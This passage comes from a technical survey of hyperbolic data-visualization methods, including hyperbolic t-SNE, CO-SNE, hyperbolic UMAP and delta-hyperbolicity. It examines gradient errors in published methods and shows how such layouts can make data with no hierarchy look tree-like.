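p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over every point except i.

t-SNE averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points n, which gives one value per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. The user sets the widths σᵢ indirectly by choosing a "perplexity", which acts as the effective number of neighbours and is usually between 5 and 50.

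In the seven-word tree, with path lengths as distances and σ = 1 for *dog*, *mammal* gets a probability of 0.68, *whale* and *animal* 0.15 each, *bird* 0.012, and *owl* and *penguin* 0.0004 each, for a perplexity of about 2.4. If *owl* were 40 steps away instead of 4, the loss would hardly change. This makes hierarchies harder to draw, because the top levels of a tree show up mainly in the long distances between branches. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* notes that programs usually set p(j|i) to exactly zero for everything beyond the nearest neighbours.

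In the layout, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l.

It then moves the points y by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Each pair acts like a spring that pulls its two points together when pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and pushes them apart when it is smaller.

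t-SNE uses the t-curve for its heavy tail. Its predecessor, SNE, also used a Gaussian in the layout, and its plots were crowded because a plane has too little room around each point for the many moderately close neighbours possible in a high-dimensional space. A pair whose similarity should be a hundredth of the maximum sits 2.1 apart under SNE's curve, exp(−d²), but 9.9 apart under the t-curve. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) attributes the reduced crowding and better plots to this heavier tail.

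Clusters in t-SNE plots need to be interpreted with some caution, even in Euclidean space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weakly separated. In one of their examples, the plot shows two obvious clusters even though the input points are nearly equidistant.

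### Moving the layout into the disk

The most direct hyperbolic version is the one that Skrodzki, van Geffen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating hyperbolic t-SNE*, use. It leaves the input probabilities alone and changes only the distance in the layout:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + d(yₖ, yₗ)²)⁻¹,

where d is hyperbolic distance in the Poincaré disk. The loss is still C. Activations can go in as they are, without an exponential map, and the perplexity setting adapts the widths σᵢ to whatever scale they have. This avoids the trouble that a fixed σ causes in Poincaré maps.

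The descent step has to be adapted to the disk, as in Poincaré maps. The standard Riemannian step, with learning rate η, is

yᵢ ← exp at yᵢ of ( −η · (1 − ‖yᵢ‖²)²/4 · ∂C/∂yᵢ ).

The factor (1 − ‖yᵢ‖²)²/4 is the inverse of the disk's metric. It is 0.25 at the centre, 0.009 at radius 0.9 and 0.0001 at radius 0.99, so it shrinks the step where the page is most compressed. The exponential map at y then carries the point along a shortest path instead of a straight line on the page:

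exp at y of (v) = y ⊕ [ tanh( ‖v‖ / (1 − ‖y‖²) ) · v/‖v‖ ].

When y is the centre, this is the exponential map from before. For any other y, the operation ⊕ shifts the result so that the path starts at y. Poincaré maps use the same formula to re-centre a finished layout.

### The polar quadtree

Every step needs the repulsion between all pairs of points, about four billion pairs for 90,000 points. The standard shortcut in flat t-SNE is the Barnes–Hut method, which divides the plot into four squares, each of those into four more, and so on. When a square is small relative to its distance from a point, the method does one calculation with the square's midpoint instead of one for each point inside it.

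Skrodzki and colleagues start from a ring that contains all the points and cut each cell in two by angle and in two by radius, because hyperbolic space has no squares that divide into four smaller copies of themselves. They took this polar quadtree from work on random graphs, where the radial cut gives cells of equal hyperbolic area. For a disk of hyperbolic radius 5, that rule puts the first cut at 4.3, which leaves very large cells around the centre, where t-SNE layouts start. Cutting halfway along the radius instead saved 11 to 64 per cent of the time per step, depending on the dataset. They approximate the midpoints with a closed-form formula, since an exact hyperbolic average would need a separate optimization in every cell.

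The table gives the average time for one step on each full dataset and the share of points whose nearest neighbour in the layout has a different class label.

| Data | Points | Seconds, exact | Seconds, quadtree | Label error, exact | Label error, quadtree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene expression | 5,372 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 4.13% | 4.11% |
| Simulated blood cells | 8,000 | 2.57 | 0.30 | 20.46% | 21.39% |
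| Planarian cells | 21,612 | 19.3 | 1.62 | 15.89% | 16.12% |
| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 191 | 4.57 | 4.12% | 3.96% |
| WordNet | 82,115 | 273 | 4.84 | – | – |
| *C. elegans* cells | 89,701 | 316 | 6.31 | 29.40% | 26.07% |

The full *C. elegans* layout took 45 minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas Poincaré maps took two to three hours on a graphics card for 40,000 of the same cells. The shortcut changes the gradient by only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and the final loss by at most a few parts in a million. These scores compare the fast layout with the slow one. The label errors show that digits or cell types stay together, but none of the tests measures whether a layout gets the levels of a hierarchy right.

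With the usual learning rate, layouts moved quickly to the edge of the disk, so Skrodzki and colleagues divided the rate by 1,000. They also stopped each run when any point came within 0.0001 of the edge or after 750 ordinary steps, whichever came first. They explain that the disk is small in hyperbolic terms, and put the distance between opposite points at that margin at about 80. The hyperbolic distance formula gives 19.8, which makes the disk smaller still. A layout stopped by this rule may still be spreading, in which case its appearance depends partly on when the run ended.

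### A missing factor in the gradient

The correction came from the same group. Xia (2025), in *Revisiting Hyperbolic t-SNE*, a master's thesis that Skrodzki helped to supervise at TU Delft, found that *Accelerating hyperbolic t-SNE* and an earlier method called CO-SNE had both differentiated the loss incorrectly. The correct gradient is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) · (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ · dᵢⱼ · ∂dᵢⱼ/∂yᵢ.

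Both papers leave out the standalone factor dᵢⱼ. It is needed because the t-curve contains the squared distance, and the derivative of d² is 2d times the derivative of d.

Xia suspects that the error comes from the original t-SNE paper, whose appendix omits the same factor d and also gives the derivative of the distance as yᵢ − yⱼ instead of (yᵢ − yⱼ)/‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖. In flat space the missing d and the missing 1/d cancel, so the final t-SNE formula is correct. The later papers use the correct derivative of hyperbolic distance, so nothing cancels the missing d. h-SNE, which adds a hyperbolic term to flat t-SNE, has the right factor, and the Poincaré maps paper doesn't give its gradient.

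The wrong gradient still pushes or pulls each pair in the right direction, but the force is ten times too strong for points 0.1 apart and ten times too weak for points 10 apart. If some layout matched every pᵢⱼ exactly, both the correct and the wrong gradient would be zero there. Real layouts balance conflicting forces from different pairs, so changing the relative strengths of those forces changes the layout. In Xia's plots, the wrong gradient piled similar points on top of each other, so the layouts seemed to contain fewer points than they did.

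The second fault in Skrodzki and colleagues' program, according to Xia, is that it leaves out the inverse metric, although their paper describes the procedure correctly. By the formulas above, this makes a step 4 times too long at the centre, 111 times at radius 0.9 and about 10,000 times at radius 0.99. A lower learning rate can compensate for the factor of 4 but not for the growth towards the edge. That growth probably explains some of the rush outward. The speed figures should still hold despite both faults, since the quadtree saves the same work either way, but the label errors were measured on layouts from the faulty procedure.

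To see how much this matters, Xia ran three versions on samples of up to 10,000 points from MNIST, *C. elegans*, planarian cells and WordNet, with a perplexity of 30. The correct gradient reached the lowest loss on all four datasets. The wrong gradient with the inverse metric came second, and the version without the metric came last because its points soon got so close to the edge that the program blocked further steps. The correct version started slowly because its points began within 0.0001 of the centre, where every dᵢⱼ is tiny and the extra factor makes every force tiny too.

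### Why finished layouts pile up at the edge

Fixing the gradient made the pictures worse. When Xia let the runs converge, both gradients pushed the points to the edge of the disk, and little readable structure remained except in the planarian data. Partway through the runs with the correct gradient, the layouts did show structure, but it disappeared as the loss kept falling, so the unreadable layouts scored better on the measure the method optimizes.

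The heavy tail of the t-curve is responsible. The part of the disk within radius 0.99, roughly what a reader can make out, is 10.6 across. Under the t-curve, a pair whose similarity should be a hundredth of the maximum needs a distance of 9.9, nearly that whole width. A pair at a thousandth needs 31.6, and two points that far apart, on opposite sides and equally far from the centre, would each lie within three ten-millionths of the edge. A reader can zoom out of a flat plot to see distant points, but the disk already shows the whole hyperbolic plane. Points that seem to coincide at the edge may also be far apart. On a single ray from the centre, points at radius 0.999 and radius 0.9999999999 are 16.1 apart, which is further than two points at radius 0.999 on opposite sides of the disk.

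Xia therefore went back to SNE's Gaussian and replaced the t-curve with exp(−d²/2σ²), calling the result hyperbolic SNE. The gradient becomes

∂C/∂yᵢ = (2/σ²) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) · dᵢⱼ · ∂dᵢⱼ/∂yᵢ.

With σ² = 0.2, the setting in the main experiments, two points with a hundredth of the maximum similarity need to be only 1.4 apart. The layouts stayed inside the disk on all four datasets and kept their structure after convergence. The result depends on σ², though. On MNIST, σ² = 0.01 left all the points clumped at the centre, and σ² = 5 sent them to the edge again.

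So the user largely decides how hyperbolic the picture is. Widening the curve has the same effect on the loss as making the curvature more negative, because both change only the ratio of distance to width. If SNE's original curve exp(−d²) is the standard, then setting σ² = 0.2 in the unit disk is equivalent to using that curve in a space of curvature −0.4, and setting σ² = 5 is equivalent to using it at curvature −10. The data don't determine which value to use, although comparing the final losses might favour one.

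### Artificial trees and neighbour scores

Xia also tested the methods on data with a known hierarchy. Each node of an artificial tree was a small cluster of points, and distances between clusters followed the branches. The smallest tree had two children per node (63 nodes in total) and the largest had four (1,365 nodes), both with a depth of 5. Flat t-SNE kept parents near their children, but without drawn edges and colours it was hard to tell that the data came from a tree, and the larger trees became cluttered. Neither hyperbolic version recreated a perfect tree, but both placed the root near the centre and deeper nodes generally nearer the edge. The t-curve pushed the larger trees outward quickly, while the Gaussian spread their levels more gradually.

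This test of hyperbolic t-SNE is the most relevant to the question of hierarchy, because the method received only distances and the layout showed a depth ordering. But Xia judged the plots by eye and does not report a correlation between radius and depth or a count of correctly placed parents. The trees were also perfectly balanced, so the root was both the top node and the most central one. In a lopsided tree, another node could easily end up in the middle, as *mammal* did in the earlier example.

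On the real datasets, Xia measured how well each layout preserved neighbours. For each point and every k up to 30, Xia counted how many of the point's k nearest neighbours in the layout were among its 30 nearest in the original data, then divided that count by k to get precision and by 30 to get recall. The correct t-SNE gradient scored higher than the wrong one, but only slightly at larger k. The Gaussian did worst on every dataset except the planarian cells, and it trailed by the most on MNIST, which has no obvious hierarchy.

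Xia suggests that tightly packed points swap neighbours after very small moves, and that the Gaussian treats many different distances as equally negligible. Both explanations are plausible but untested. Most of the readable layouts preserve neighbours less well than the others, and the evidence that they are better is visual.

### CO-SNE

The direct version assumes that the input is flat. Guo, Guo and Yu (2021), in *CO-SNE*, wanted to visualize data that are already hyperbolic, such as the output of a network with a hyperbolic final layer. CO-SNE takes points in a high-dimensional Poincaré ball and returns points in the disk. For the input probabilities it uses a hyperbolic normal distribution, which is the Gaussian with hyperbolic distance in place of flat distance. For the layout it uses a hyperbolic Cauchy distribution,

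f(d) = (1/πγ) · γ² / (d² + γ²),

which is the t-curve when γ = 1. Guo and colleagues set γ to 0.1.

Guo and colleagues argue that the hyperbolic t-curve repels too little, so that points cluster together, whereas Xia found that it drives them apart until they hit the edge. This apparent contradiction arises because Guo and colleagues analysed the start of a run, when all the points are close together and the forces are weak, while Xia looked at the end. Guo and colleagues also claim that the hyperbolic t-curve has no heavy tail, but this holds at most for a plot against position on the page. Measured in hyperbolic distance, the tail is as heavy as it is in flat space. At a distance of 5, the curve has fallen to 0.04, while a Gaussian with σ = 1 has fallen to 0.000004.

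A small γ helps because it makes distances count as if they were longer, by a factor of ten when γ = 0.1. This strengthens the early repulsion and shortens the distances that the layout needs by the same factor. A pair whose similarity is a hundredth of the maximum then has to be only 1.0 apart, so CO-SNE should be less prone than the direct version to end up at the edge, although Xia didn't test it. Setting γ = 0.1 is equivalent to using the t-curve in a space of curvature −0.01.

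The other addition is a second loss, which compares each point's radius in the input with its radius in the layout:

H = (1/m) Σᵢ (‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ‖²)²,

where m is the number of points. The total loss is λ₁C + λ₂H, usually with λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.01. H joins in only after 500 steps, because points near the edge are hard to move. Guo and colleagues added it on the grounds that a point's distance from the centre shows its level in the tree.

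H copies the input radius into the picture, which is reasonable if training has put general items near the centre and specific ones near the edge. For ordinary activations it is a serious problem, because vector length then looks like depth. Suppose a researcher uses the exponential map to place two activations in the ball, and they point the same way but have lengths 0.5 and 2. They enter at radii 0.46 and 0.96, and H keeps the first near the "root" and the second among the "leaves", whatever the inputs mean. The resulting rings would be faithful to the input, but they would be evidence of a hierarchy only if someone had shown separately that length tracks depth in that network.

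H also preserves Euclidean radius, not hyperbolic distance from the centre. Radii of 0.99 and 0.999 are a hyperbolic distance of 2.3 apart, while 0.1 and 0.5 are only 0.9 apart, yet H penalizes confusing the first pair less than a hundredth as much as confusing the second. It therefore preserves any levels near the edge least well.

### What the CO-SNE tests measured

The synthetic test used five clusters of 20 points in a five-dimensional ball. One cluster was centred on the origin, and the other four lay on separate axes at radii 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Guo and colleagues plotted the points with PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, HoroPCA, the direct hyperbolic t-SNE and CO-SNE, and judged that only CO-SNE preserved both the clusters and their distances from the centre. Standard t-SNE and UMAP were at a disadvantage because they measured the input with Euclidean distance, which greatly understates the gaps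 between points near the edge of the ball.

The comparison was visual, and the five clusters in the data are not all distinct. The three inner centres are between 0.2 and 0.45 apart in hyperbolic distance, while each cluster has unit variance, so the three must overlap almost completely. The data therefore form one broad group in the middle and two further out. They also have no tree structure, since no cluster is the parent of another. The test can show whether a layout keeps central points near the centre and distant points far from it, which is exactly what CO-SNE optimizes through H. When Guo and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in the same test, the clusters remained but the ordering by radius was lost. When they set λ₁ to zero, the radii were roughly right but the clusters were lost.

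Guo and colleagues compared CO-SNE only with HoroPCA on trained networks. They trained a hyperbolic network to classify MNIST digits, took its 64-dimensional features for 100 images of each digit, and reduced them to two dimensions. A hyperbolic classifier trained on the two-dimensional points was right 61.2 per cent of the time with CO-SNE and 30.2 per cent with HoroPCA, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that CO-SNE separates classes better. Guo and colleagues also see "a clear hierarchical structure" in the plot, but they don't name a hierarchy of digits that it should match. Their plots of a Poincaré variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a five-dimensional ball, have the same limitation, and they report no score for them.

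Two other datasets do have a hierarchy. One is a ten-dimensional embedding of WordNet's mammals, trained on the taxonomy like the one in the HoroPCA paper. CO-SNE put *feline* and *canine* close to *carnivore*, and HoroPCA did not. The other dataset, 532 mouse blood cells of nine types, is closest to the case of activations because the input was ordinary vectors. Guo and colleagues reduced these to 20 principal components and scaled them to fit inside the ball. They report that CO-SNE captured the known order of development, but that the data were not centred. H measures every radius from the origin, so a different origin would have given the cells different apparent depths.

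### UMAP on a hyperboloid

UMAP starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each link. The two directions can disagree, so it combines them as

pᵢⱼ = p(i|j) + p(j|i) − p(i|j) · p(j|i),

a formula that *HUMAP* (2021), a multi-level version for flat plots, also uses. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2 combine to 0.6, the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. UMAP then places the points with a spectral method, which derives starting positions from the graph, and adjusts them so that linked points attract and others repel.

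UMAP's hyperbolic option changes only the last stage, the layout. The neighbour graph is the same as for a flat plot, so any difference between the two pictures comes from the layout space and the optimization. The documentation page *Embedding to non-Euclidean spaces* explains that the program doesn't work directly in the Poincaré disk because an optimization step can carry a point beyond the edge, where distances have no meaning. The program instead uses the hyperboloid, also called the Lorentz model, as h-MDS does. It moves each point in two free coordinates, x and y, and computes the third as z = √(1 + x² + y²). After the run, the user divides x and y by 1 + z to place the point in the disk.

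A point at x = 3, y = 0 has z = 3.16 and maps to radius 0.72 in the disk. At x = 10 the radius is 0.90, and at x = 100 it is 0.99.

x and y can take any value, which solves the problem of the edge, but these coordinates also distort distance. At x = 10, a sideways step of one unit covers a hyperbolic distance of about 1, while an outward step of one unit covers only 0.1. The gradient in the outward direction shrinks by the same factor. If the program takes plain steps in x and y, as the documentation describes, then a point at x = 10 moves in or out about a hundred times less than it would with a Riemannian step, while its sideways movement is unaffected. Radius in the finished picture, which readers interpret as depth, could therefore depend heavily on the starting positions.

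The documentation demonstrates the option with a "bonus" example on a small set of handwritten digits. The example includes no score, and the digits have no hierarchy to recover. Researchers have used similar plots since. *Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Spatial Biology* offers an open-source tool for hyperbolic UMAP alongside a study of breast-cancer cells, but the study's measurements are of the hyperbolic autoencoder that produced the cell representations, not the UMAP plots.

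The advantage over flat representations that *Hyperbolic Representation Learning for Spatial Biology* reports therefore applies to that network, not to the plots.

*HIER* (2022) applies UMAP with the hyperboloid distance to a neural network's image features and presents the tree-like plot as proof that the network discovers meaningful hierarchies. But the network's training included a term that rewards hierarchical arrangement. *More Than A Shortcut* (2025) plots features from a network that can give its answer at any of three exits. The first exit's features lie near the centre of the disk and the last exit's near the edge. The paper attributes this ordering to a training loss that imposes it, so the plot confirms that the loss worked but doesn't show what hyperbolic UMAP would produce for a network trained without such a loss.

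## What a hyperbolic layout imposes on data without a hierarchy

Data without a hierarchy can show how much of the tree in a plot comes from the method, which networks trained towards a hierarchy can't do. In the simplest cases, a little arithmetic is enough to work this out.

### The centre is a free choice

Suppose items a, b and c form a chain, with 1 unit between neighbours and 2 units between a and c. With b at the centre of the Poincaré disk, a and c lie on opposite sides at Euclidean radius 0.46, and the plot looks like a root with two children. Sliding the plane along the chain until a is at the centre puts b at radius 0.46 and c at 0.76. The plot then looks like a root, its child and its grandchild, although the hyperbolic distances between the items haven't changed.

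The slide is a translation of the hyperbolic plane, the same operation that moves a chosen root to the centre of a Poincaré map. *Browser-based Hyperbolic Visualization of Graphs* (Miller, Kobourov and Huroyan, 2022) describes a graph-drawing tool in which dragging the picture applies such translations repeatedly, so the user can move any node to the centre.

A loss that depends only on distances has the same value for both pictures. Poincaré maps, hyperbolic scaling and the direct version of hyperbolic t-SNE all use such a loss, so the apparent root in their layouts comes from the starting positions, a centring rule or the researcher's choice.

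Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, also note that all points of the ball are equivalent in hyperbolic geometry. In their image classifiers, however, the centre is special because ordinary flat layers feed into the hyperbolic output. After training, ambiguous images tend to lie near the centre and clear ones near the edge. If a hyperbolic layout is instead computed after training from ordinary activations, nothing similar gives its centre a meaning.

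### Every flat layout has a hyperbolic copy

Near the centre of the disk, hyperbolic distance is almost exactly twice the distance on the page, so a flat layout almost keeps its proportions when shrunk and placed there. If yᵢ are the flat positions and ε is a small number, the points εyᵢ/2 have hyperbolic distances of about ε‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖. Dividing by ε recovers the flat distances, with an error that vanishes as ε shrinks.

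The corners of a square, which are as far from a tree as four points in flat space can be, show how fast this happens. The diagonal of a flat square is 1.414 times its side. In the hyperbolic plane, the ratio is 1.413 when the corners are 0.1 units from the centre and 1.32 when they are 1 unit from it.

So when a method is free to choose the scale or the curvature, its best hyperbolic layout is at least as good as its best flat one, whatever the data. An equally good fit is no evidence of a tree. A slightly better one is weak evidence, since the hyperbolic method had an extra setting to tune. (The argument doesn't apply to a t-SNE layout with a fixed curve in a disk of fixed curvature, because shrinking that layout changes all its similarities.)

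With the scale fixed, the comparison is more informative. Miller and colleagues laid out three small graphs on a sphere, in the flat plane and in the hyperbolic plane, and scored each layout by its average relative error in distance, where lower is better.

| Graph | Sphere | Flat plane | Hyperbolic plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.130 | 0.244 | 0.265 |
| Lattice | 0.242 | 0.149 | 0.231 |
| Tree | 0.194 | 0.128 | 0.068 |

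Each graph fits best in the geometry one would expect. But by the copying argument, the cube and the lattice also have hyperbolic layouts at least as good as their flat ones, so either the scale or the optimizer must have kept these runs away from the flat limit. Miller and colleagues' default setting scales the longest distance to 10 units, at which hyperbolic space is far from flat. Their optional search for the best scale shrank the input distances for a triangular lattice to 0.22 of their original size.

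At a fixed scale, a hyperbolic layout distorts cycles more than a flat one does. Take a ring of 100 nodes, each 1 step from the next, so that opposite nodes are 50 steps apart. If neighbours are placed 1 apart, opposite nodes are 31.8 apart on a flat circle but only 7.0 apart on a hyperbolic one. With 1,000 nodes, opposite nodes are 500 steps apart in the graph but only 11.6 apart on the hyperbolic circle. *Quantitative measure equivalence between amenable groups* (2020) shows that the distortion of an n-node cycle in a hyperbolic graph grows like n/log n. Shrinking the cycle can't avoid this distortion in a hyperbolic graph, because distinct nodes of a graph are always at least one step apart. *Metric embedding, hyperbolic space, and social networks* derives similar lower bounds and identifies cycles and square lattices as simple graphs that are hard to place in hyperbolic space.

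Hyperbolic geometry therefore can't turn everything into a good tree, but a poor fit may not be visible in the picture. The 100-node cycle becomes a ring at Euclidean radius 0.94, and shortest paths between opposite nodes run through the middle. A reader could easily mistake the ring for the leaves of a tree whose root is missing. The distance error would reveal the problem, but many papers print the picture without reporting that error.

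### Random vectors form a star

Noise is a harder case, because hyperbolic space can fit it very well. If we draw 100 vectors with 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates each, the squared distance between any two is a sum of 4,096 independent terms, so the random variations largely average out. The distances are about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1, and nearly all 4,950 pairs are between 87 and 94 apart. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same effect for the embeddings used in search systems, where it makes the nearest neighbour hardly nearer than anything else.

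Points that are all the same distance apart have an exact tree metric. The tree is a star with one unseen hub and each point at the end of its own branch, here 45.25 units long. The star does not arrange the points into groups or levels, yet it passes every test that checks only whether distances match some tree.

It also fits the hyperbolic plane far better than the flat one. *Constant Curvature Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) proves that even a star with three leaves, such as *mammal* and its neighbours, has a distortion of at least 1.15 in flat space of any dimension. The hyperbolic plane has no such limit. For the 100 random vectors, space the points evenly around a ring of hyperbolic radius 35. By the approximation for points far from the centre, which Krioukov, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Hyperbolic Geometry of Complex Networks*, also use, two points separated by an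 angle θ are

70 + 2 ln sin(θ/2)

apart. Neighbours on the ring are at 63.1 and opposite points at 70, so all the distances lie within about 11 per cent of each other. On a flat ring, the longest distance would be 32 times the shortest, and even the most compact flat arrangement would have a ratio of roughly 10. A larger ring improves the hyperbolic fit further, because the difference of 6.9 stays the same while the distances grow.

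The ring of radius 35 lies about 10⁻¹⁵ from the edge of the disk, so in a plot it would be indistinguishable from the border. At Euclidean radius 0.99, where the points are still distinguishable, the ratio of longest to shortest distance is 2.9, which is much closer to equidistance than any flat plot can get. So a hyperbolic fit that is clearly better than a flat one doesn't establish that the data has a hierarchy with levels.

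Noise can also produce an apparent depth ordering. Half of the variance in the distances comes from the lengths of the vectors, because a longer vector tends to be a little further from all the others. A hyperbolic layout can fit this by placing longer vectors further out, which lengthens their branches of the star and makes vector length look like depth, as can happen in CO-SNE.

Real activations, by contrast, vary much more in some directions than in others. Their effective number of directions is m = (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components. For Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2m) of their mean, which is 1.1 per cent for the 4,096 equal coordinates and 10 per cent when m is 50. Near-equidistance is therefore a greater risk when the variance is spread over many directions than when a few dominate.

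A related line of work describes high-dimensional data as ultrametric, meaning that the two longest sides of every triangle are equal, as they are when the points are leaves at the same depth in a rooted tree. *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008) measures the share of 300 random triangles that meet this condition. In three runs on Gaussian data with 200,000 dimensions, the shares were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96. *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* reports the same tendency for uniformly distributed points and random binary strings, neither of which have clusters. The triangles meet the condition because they are nearly equilateral, which doesn't require any nesting in the data.

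High dimension can also make a real hierarchy clearer in the distances between points. Zubarev (2013), in *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, proves that distances between suitably distributed random points converge to an ultrametric whose values depend only on the variances of the coordinates, and gives a procedure for generating ultrametric trees of any shape. For example, if each vector is the sum of a random part shared by its group and a random part of its own, both with variance 1 in all 4,096 coordinates, then vectors in the same group are about 90.5 apart and vectors in different groups about 128 apart. The distances cluster around two values, instead of one as they would in noise.

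Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask when a layout can keep linked points closer than some threshold and unlinked points further apart. They prove that for most graphs on n points, and for many graphs with clear clusters, the number of dimensions has to grow like log n, even if the layout can use curved spaces. They measure dimension by how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball. In the hyperbolic plane that number has no upper limit, so their result doesn't rule out good hyperbolic plots.

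In a star graph, a hub is connected to many leaves that are not connected to each other. In the flat plane, at most five leaves can lie within a given distance of the hub while staying farther than that from each other, but in the hyperbolic plane, 100 leaves can do so at a distance of about 7. A hyperbolic plot may therefore preserve neighbours better simply because a few points have many neighbours that are unrelated to each other.

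### Delta-hyperbolicity needs no layout

Testing the distances themselves avoids these problems. Delta-hyperbolicity (δ) uses only the distances between points, so it doesn't involve a disk, a centre or a random start. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. δ is half the largest gap between the top two sums, taken over all sets of four points.

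Programs usually compute it from the Gromov product,

(y, z)ₓ = ½ [ d(x, y) + d(x, z) − d(y, z) ].

In a tree, this is the length of path that y and z share, starting from x. Seen from *animal*, *dog* and *whale* share one step, up to *mammal*, while *dog* and *owl* share none. The four-point condition then reads

(x, z)_w ≥ min( (x, y)_w , (y, z)_w ) − δ.

Khrulkov and colleagues fix one base point w and calculate δ from a matrix of these products, which is much faster but can underestimate δ by up to half. They report δ_rel = 2δ/D, where D is the largest distance in the data, to remove the effect of scale. Some papers leave out the 2, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

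On this scale, Khrulkov and colleagues found 0 for a random tree, 0.18 for points in the Poincaré disk and 0.97 for points on a sphere. They then measured Euclidean distances between the features that three standard image networks computed for samples of 1,000 images from four datasets. These distances gave values from 0.17 to 0.26 on the scale. Since these values are closer to 0 than to 1, they concluded that the image data are strongly hyperbolic. Chlenski and colleagues repeated these measurements to check their own software. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) draws the same conclusion about the pixel features of its networks.

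A value of 1 is the wrong yardstick for such features. The sphere gets close to 1 because its distances run along the surface. Straight-line distances can't get there, and the reason is Ptolemy's inequality. Label any four points in flat space so that d(x, y) + d(z, w) is the largest of the three sums, and write a and b for those two distances and M for the second-largest sum. Then

ab ≤ d(x, z)·d(y, w) + d(x, w)·d(y, z).

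Each product on the right multiplies two numbers whose sum is at most M, so each is at most M²/4. Hence ab ≤ M²/2, or M ≥ √(2ab), and the gap a + b − M is at most a + b − √(2ab). When a and b both equal the diameter D, this limit is (2 − √2)D, or 0.586D. If one of them is less than half the other, the triangle inequality gives a tighter limit, because M is at least the longer one, so the gap is at most the shorter one, which is less than 0.5D. If the longer one equals D, the limit rises steadily from 0.5D to 0.586D as the shorter one grows from D/2 to D.

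δ cannot exceed 0.293 of the diameter, so δ_rel cannot exceed 0.586. The square reaches this limit. Khrulkov and colleagues' values of 0.17 to 0.26 are still in the lower half of the possible range, but they are much less striking than they would be if δ_rel could reach 1.

By the usual reading of δ_rel, random Gaussian vectors would be more hyperbolic than the image features, and more hyperbolic than Khrulkov and colleagues' sample from the hyperbolic plane itself. For any four of the Gaussian vectors, the gap between one pairing's sum of distances and the average of the other two sums has a standard deviation of about 1.2. With 1,000 vectors there are about 124 billion such gaps, and the largest should be about 8, so δ is at most about 4. The diameter is about 95, which makes δ_rel no more than about 0.09.

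Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, use Gaussian points as a warning. As the dimension grows, the points' δ goes to zero, but the triangles between them, drawn in the surrounding flat space, stay just as fat. A researcher who sees only the small δ might wrongly conclude that the points came from a hyperbolic space. At the opposite extreme, points along a straight line can mislead in the same way, because they form a path, which is a tree, so their δ is exactly zero.

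Khrulkov and colleagues also use δ_rel to choose the curvature of a hyperbolic layer, with the formula c = (0.144/δ_rel)². It gives about 0.33 for their images and would give about 2.6 for the Gaussian noise, so the data with no structure would get the most curved space. The constant 0.144 seems to be twice what it should be. It was calculated using 12.2 as the diameter of the part of the disk within Euclidean radius 0.99999, but 12.2 is the radius of that region in hyperbolic distance. Using the full diameter of 24.4 would halve the constant and cut the estimate for images to about 0.08. They report that 0.05 sometimes worked better in their experiments, which is at least consistent with this correction.

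Calculating δ after mapping the data into hyperbolic space brings back the original problem, that the result may reflect the space as well as the data. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) calculates δ this way for the "slots" in which a vision model represents separate objects. Scores tend to be lower at stronger curvature, but the paper acknowledges that this trend may partly reflect the target space and treats it as preliminary evidence only.

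The worst-case value, δ, is also less robust than an average over sets of four points. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) starts from a tree with extra rings, which has a small, constant δ, and shows that adding some random links between its leaves will very probably raise δ to the order of the graph's diameter. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the average and the maximum for distances between whole language models, not between activations. Relative to the diameter, the average was 0.015 and the maximum was between 0.12 and 0.16, so a few sets of four were about ten times less tree-like than average.

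A low average does have a guaranteed meaning. Yim (2026), in *A quantitative tree-likeness bound from average hyperbolicity*, treats the Gromov product as a similarity between points and asks how closely some tree can reproduce it. If similarities run from 0 to b and the average violation of the three-point condition is H, there is a tree with a mean error of at most

2.8512 · (b²H)^(1/3).

The guarantee is weak at practical values. With b = 1, an average violation of 0.001 ensures only that the mean error is below 0.29, and a violation above 0.043 gives no guarantee. The theorem also allows the tree to be a star. Random vectors with a low δ are close to a tree, but not one that would normally be called a hierarchy.

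### An atlas of language-model hidden states

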